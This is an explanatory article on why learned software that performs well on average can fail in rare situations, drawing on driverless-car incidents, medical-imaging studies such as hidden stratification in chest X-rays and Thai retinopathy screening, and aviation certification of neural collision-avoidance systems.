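Suppose a developer claims that its cars enter a closed lane at most once in 10,000 encounters with a closure, and the fleet then records three entries in 5,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the expected number would be 0.5, and the chance of three or more would be about 1.4 per cent. The developer should doubt the claim and act, even though nobody has been hurt.

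That calculation treats the three entries as independent. If three cars made the same mistake at one site on one night, the entries are closer to a single event, and the chance of at least one such event is 39 per cent. This is much weaker statistical evidence against the claim, but it is still a reason to investigate, because 30 cars could have made the same mistake there.

Once engineers know the cause, they can turn the incident into a regression test, which they run on every later version of the software to confirm that the fault has not returned. For the hand-signal crash, the test might recreate the junction, hide the officer for three seconds and require the car to stay still. Engineers would then vary how long the officer is hidden, which vehicle blocks the view and where the officer stands. Without those variations, the software could pass the test and still let the car move off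 after four seconds.

Regression tests can also protect behaviour that already works, such as waiting behind a stopped school bus. But most come from past incidents, so they are better at stopping a fault from returning than at finding a new one.

Koopman wants developers to fix an edge case the first time they see it instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story, and to treat a dangerous event as a safety problem even if nobody was hurt. The closed-lane incidents that followed Waymo's June update show that a quick repair is not always enough.

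### A good average and a bad tail

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

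Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). That is 68 per cent lower than the human rate, which implies about four per million miles for human drivers, or around 200 crashes over the same distance. Chance could plausibly change the count of 64 by about 16 either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

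The exact figure warrants caution because the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's reported incidents a person would have reported to the police. Roughly half of all crashes are never reported to the police, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, whose headline also names Texas as an exception to the results. Fifty million miles is too little driving to draw many conclusions about deaths.

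The overall advantage is still credible, partly because it has a simple explanation. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the study's lead author, Eric Teoh, noted that the cars don't get drunk or distracted and have never run off the road into trees. People fail in these ways on ordinary roads, where most driving takes place.

A car can avoid most of these crashes and still drive worse than people do in unusual situations. The following example is invented, but its overall rates match the study's.

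| Situation | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Driverless crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Unusual | 0.1% | 8 | 80 |
| All driving | 100% | 4 | 1.28 |

In unusual situations, the driverless car crashes ten times as often as a person. But these situations account for only four of its 64 crashes over 50 million miles. Eliminating all four would lower the average from 1.28 to 1.20 crashes per million miles, a change too small to detect in a sample of this size. Engineers therefore couldn't use the average to find the problem or to check whether they had fixed it.

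A crash rate also leaves out some of the events that worried regulators. Waymo's closed-lane incidents aren't counted because they caused no collisions, although a car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people. The ambulance delay in San Francisco isn't counted either.

Supporters of driverless cars can fairly reply that, under restrictions, some passengers will travel with human drivers, who crash more often. That is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, which California did not do, but it is weaker against restricting freeway driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025 and had passed 100 million miles of driving by July of that year, so most of the study's 50 million miles probably come from city streets. Those miles are good evidence of how the cars drive on city streets, but they don't show how the cars behave when a freeway lane is closed.

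## How does the problem differ in medicine and aviation?

Medical software can also perform well on average but fail in rare situations. A model can read X-rays well overall and still do badly on the patients who most need it. Aviation has had less of this trouble, mainly because it has rarely used learned software for tasks that nobody could specify exactly. Failures hidden by a good average therefore seem to be a general problem of learned software, while how hard it is to specify the right behaviour depends much more on the task.

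### What a medical system is for

The developer of a medical system must state its intended use: which condition it looks for, in which patients and in what setting. This statement serves the same purpose as an ODD that lists roads and weather. For example, a developer might intend a system to screen people with diabetes in family doctors' surgeries for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness.

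Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes the trial behind the first such system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, in 2018. Among 900 primary-care patients, the system detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 90.7 per cent of the others. But a primary-care sample of that size would typically include few people with advanced disease, who are within the system's intended use and are the closest to losing their sight. If 1 per cent of the sample had advanced disease, a system that found all nine of them could still be missing up to 28 per cent of such patients, at 95 per cent confidence.

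### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In medicine, a rare case often has the same label as more common ones. "Lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour in different parts of the lung, and a model can score well on the label overall while missing one kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

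Their most worrying example is the collapsed lung. They tested a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

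| Collapsed lungs | Share of test cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

The overall figure would be 0.91 if the researchers had compared both groups with the same other X-rays, so the comparisons presumably differed somewhat. The discrepancy is small next to the gap between the groups.

A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung, whereas an untreated collapse can kill. A hospital that wanted the model to find undiagnosed cases would use it almost entirely for lungs without drains, so the relevant figure was 0.77. These lungs were a minority in the data but would be most of the cases in practice.

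A car that treats a worker's stop sign as fixed ignores context that matters. The X-ray model probably relied on context it should have ignored, because a tube is easy to see and usually accompanies a collapsed lung. The scores don't prove this, since treated and untreated lungs may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Researchers could test it by digitally removing the tubes from the images and rerunning the model.

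Subgroups can also be hard to diagnose because the signs are faint. Another model found 98.1 per cent of 643 hip fractures but only 90 per cent of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. It missed about 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, so subtle fractures were 6 per cent of the total but roughly a third of the misses.

### Looking for groups that nobody recorded

Experts can list the important groups in advance and label the test pictures to match, but this fails for any group they leave out. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may miss some. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used software to cluster the pictures by how similarly the model represented them, then compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of those in the low-error one,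 which would have been a strong hint to an investigator. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about.

The problem remained open in 2026. Developers often check a medical model's performance by attributes in patients' records, such as age or sex. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures don't always follow the attributes developers have on record. They can follow differences in equipment or anatomy, for example, and the model may have learned shortcuts specific to one hospital.

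*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that small variations in how a machine captures an image can reduce accuracy without the image being flagged as unfamiliar data. Clustering may miss these variations too, because training teaches a model to discard variations that seem irrelevant. For example, if a slight blur hides the faint edge of a collapsed lung, the model's internal representation may place that X-ray among those of healthy chests.

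Both papers promote new methods, which is a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones. But their objection also applies to training methods that concentrate on the worst-performing group, as Mobileye's Meteor does, because a person or other software must identify that group first.

A rare group can also become more common when a system is used somewhere new. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then used on very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Suppose a model is right in 95 per cent of common cases and 75 per cent of rare ones. If the rare cases make up 5 per cent of patients, its overall accuracy is 94 per cent. At a hospital where they make up 30 per cent, its accuracy falls to 89 per cent.

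### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also fail to help because of where it is used. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in Thailand used Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses.

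Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system was more than 90 per cent accurate and could in principle respond in under ten minutes.

The system's developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to protect that accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images (Retinal Physician gives a range of 8 to 39 per cent). Each photograph also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

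Suppose 1,000 patients have one photograph each, and the system rejects 220 photographs and answers 90 per cent of the rest correctly. It gives a correct answer to 702 patients, or 70 per cent of the 1,000, although its accuracy on the photographs it accepts is 90 per cent.

Rejecting a poor photograph resembles a car's safe stop, because the system detects that it can't continue and hands the case to a person. The feature worked as designed, but patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, sometimes even when the nurse believed they were healthy. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team then had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside patients' medical records before referral, which avoided some unnecessary journeys.

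These problems don't show that the system misdiagnosed the patients it did assess. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme, found that the system was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The original specification lacked a requirement for how many patients should get a usable answer under the clinics' real conditions. Regulators did not add one at the time. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that American and European clearance rules focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a system to improve patients' outcomes.

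### Why aviation relies on written requirements

Airliners operate in a far more orderly environment than cars. Licensed crews follow written procedures, and controllers keep aircraft apart. The tolerated failure rate is also much lower. By convention, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/r rule, showing this from flight experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

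Authorities therefore rely heavily on how engineers specify and check the software. In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe explains that engineers refine each requirement into an "actionable specification", which states exactly what the software must output for a given input. Engineers trace the design back to the requirements, and for the most critical software they test every possible outcome of every decision in the code. They must also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

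This approach works poorly for a neural network. The network's code contains few decisions, so engineers can easily run all of it in tests and learn very little. Perception also has no exact requirement to test against. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, other than a large collection of pictures.

One of the few properties of a picture classifier that engineers can state exactly is local robustness. Write N(x) for the label that the network gives to picture x, and x₀ for a particular picture. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every picture x,

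‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

The property holds if changing the picture by no more than δ never changes the label. Software can prove this for small networks, but the label doesn't have to be correct, so a network that called every bird a cardinal would pass.

Goodloe concludes that developers should concentrate on learned systems that have actionable specifications, such as aircraft collision avoidance. This is sensible advice for aviation, but developers of driverless cars can't follow it because their cars have to recognise pedestrians, a task that has no such specification. The "No Entry" sign detector for taxiing aircraft does use learned perception, but it only warns pilots.

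### A neural network that advises pilots

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X bases its advice to pilots on precalculated tables, which are so large that they are hard to store on certified aircraft computers. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables using less memory.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to PYCASX, an AI-based aviation system. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work, which carmakers call the operational design domain (ODD). It reserves "ODD" for the conditions that the learned component must handle.

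Developers using the framework first describe who will use the system and for what, including what happens outside its limits. They define the operational domain, divide the system into functions and identify which of these the network will perform. They then write the network's ODD, which gives the range and distribution of each input and, where possible, links it to an entry in the operational domain. Finally, they use the ODD to help choose the network's inputs and structure.

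For a network that advises pilots to climb or descend, the inputs might include the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing and the time until they meet. A storm would be in the operational domain, but it would not need an entry in the network's ODD if the network received no weather data. Turbulence could still change the climb rates, so the developers would have to include those changes in the permitted ranges.

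The ODD also determines what the training data must cover. If it allows climb rates of up to 2,500 feet a minute and the data stop at 2,000, developers can easily see the gap and fill it from the tables, which already contain the correct advice. A rare encounter therefore takes no more work to label than a common one, and developers don't have to wait for a near-collision to get an example. Developers of driverless cars have no comparable table of correct actions for street driving.

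Compression loses some information, so the safety argument has to deal with the network's errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. In a simple version of the idea, the network might reproduce 99 per cent of a table's million entries. The system could store the other 10,000 separately and look there before using the network's answer, so that its advice matched the table at every entry.

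That would be much stronger evidence than a test score, but it would show only that the system agreed with the table. If the table contained poor advice, the system would repeat it. Adaptive stress testing did find near-collisions involving ACAS X prototypes. A faulty altitude reading could also lead the system to the wrong entry.

Werner and colleagues report that their framework produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier work on the same task. This is evidence that developers can follow EASA's approach, but not that PYCASX is safe. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only some of the objectives needed for a full safety argument.

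### European rules are still in draft

In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. Industry bodies were preparing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and expected to publish it that year.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March, but as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

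In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", what the system should not be used for, and how they will detect declining performance after deployment. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Waymo's school-bus incident with the remote assistant supports this.

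Aviation has mostly avoided giving learned software as much responsibility as it has in driverless cars, so aviation's safety record doesn't show that its methods would be sufficient for those cars. EASA's highest level of automation, Level 3, covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention, and the agency added it to its draft guidance only in June 2026. Waymo's cars already carry passengers with a comparable degree of independence.

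### How the three sectors compare

The table compares a driverless taxi, a system that reads medical images and a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

| Question | Driverless taxi | Medical imaging | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far can developers restrict the environment? | By area, road and weather, but not by what other people do | By patients, equipment and setting, but not by how a disease looks | By aircraft, equipment and airspace |
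| Who can take over? | A remote assistant, usually once the car has stopped | A specialist, sometimes on another day | A trained pilot, within seconds |
| How soon do errors become visible? | Often at once, if someone is watching | Sometimes only after the disease has progressed | Usually during the encounter |
| Who defines acceptable behaviour? | Legislators, regulators and courts, with local custom | Medical specialists, who may disagree | Regulators and standards bodies, through written procedures |

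Errors are hardest to detect in medicine. A camera may record a car passing a school bus, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may notice nothing for years. Suppose a screening system clears 9,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. Doctors who examine only the people it refers will never see those 50. If specialists re-read a random 900 of the cleared images, they should find about five of the missed cases, enough to reveal a problem but probably too few to show which kind of patient the system misses.

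A specialist's diagnosis may be uncertain too. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who develops screening software, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time. In the Thai study, retinal specialists settled the reference diagnosis for each patient. Developers can test software against those diagnoses, but a "correct" result then means one that matches what the specialists decided.

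Restricting a system to certain environments helps only if it can detect when it has left them. The National Academies point out that software often does this using the same imperfect sensing as the system itself. Learned models also tend to represent only the features that their training task required, so an input that is new in some other way may not be detected as new. A separate learned detector could help, but Christensen and colleagues note that it would need its own operational design domain (ODD).

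Roads and hospitals are what the National Academies call "open worlds", where new kinds of vehicle or disease can appear even within the stated operating conditions. Developers therefore have to keep collecting data and retraining their systems. Meanwhile, the systems need a cautious response to uncertainty. In the Academies' example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer for a better view. A doctor can order another scan. An aircraft can't stop mid-flight while someone decides what to do, so a collision-avoidance system must give usable advice in every encounter. Engineers can calculate that advice in advance because they can describe an encounter with a few numbers, which they can't do for a street.
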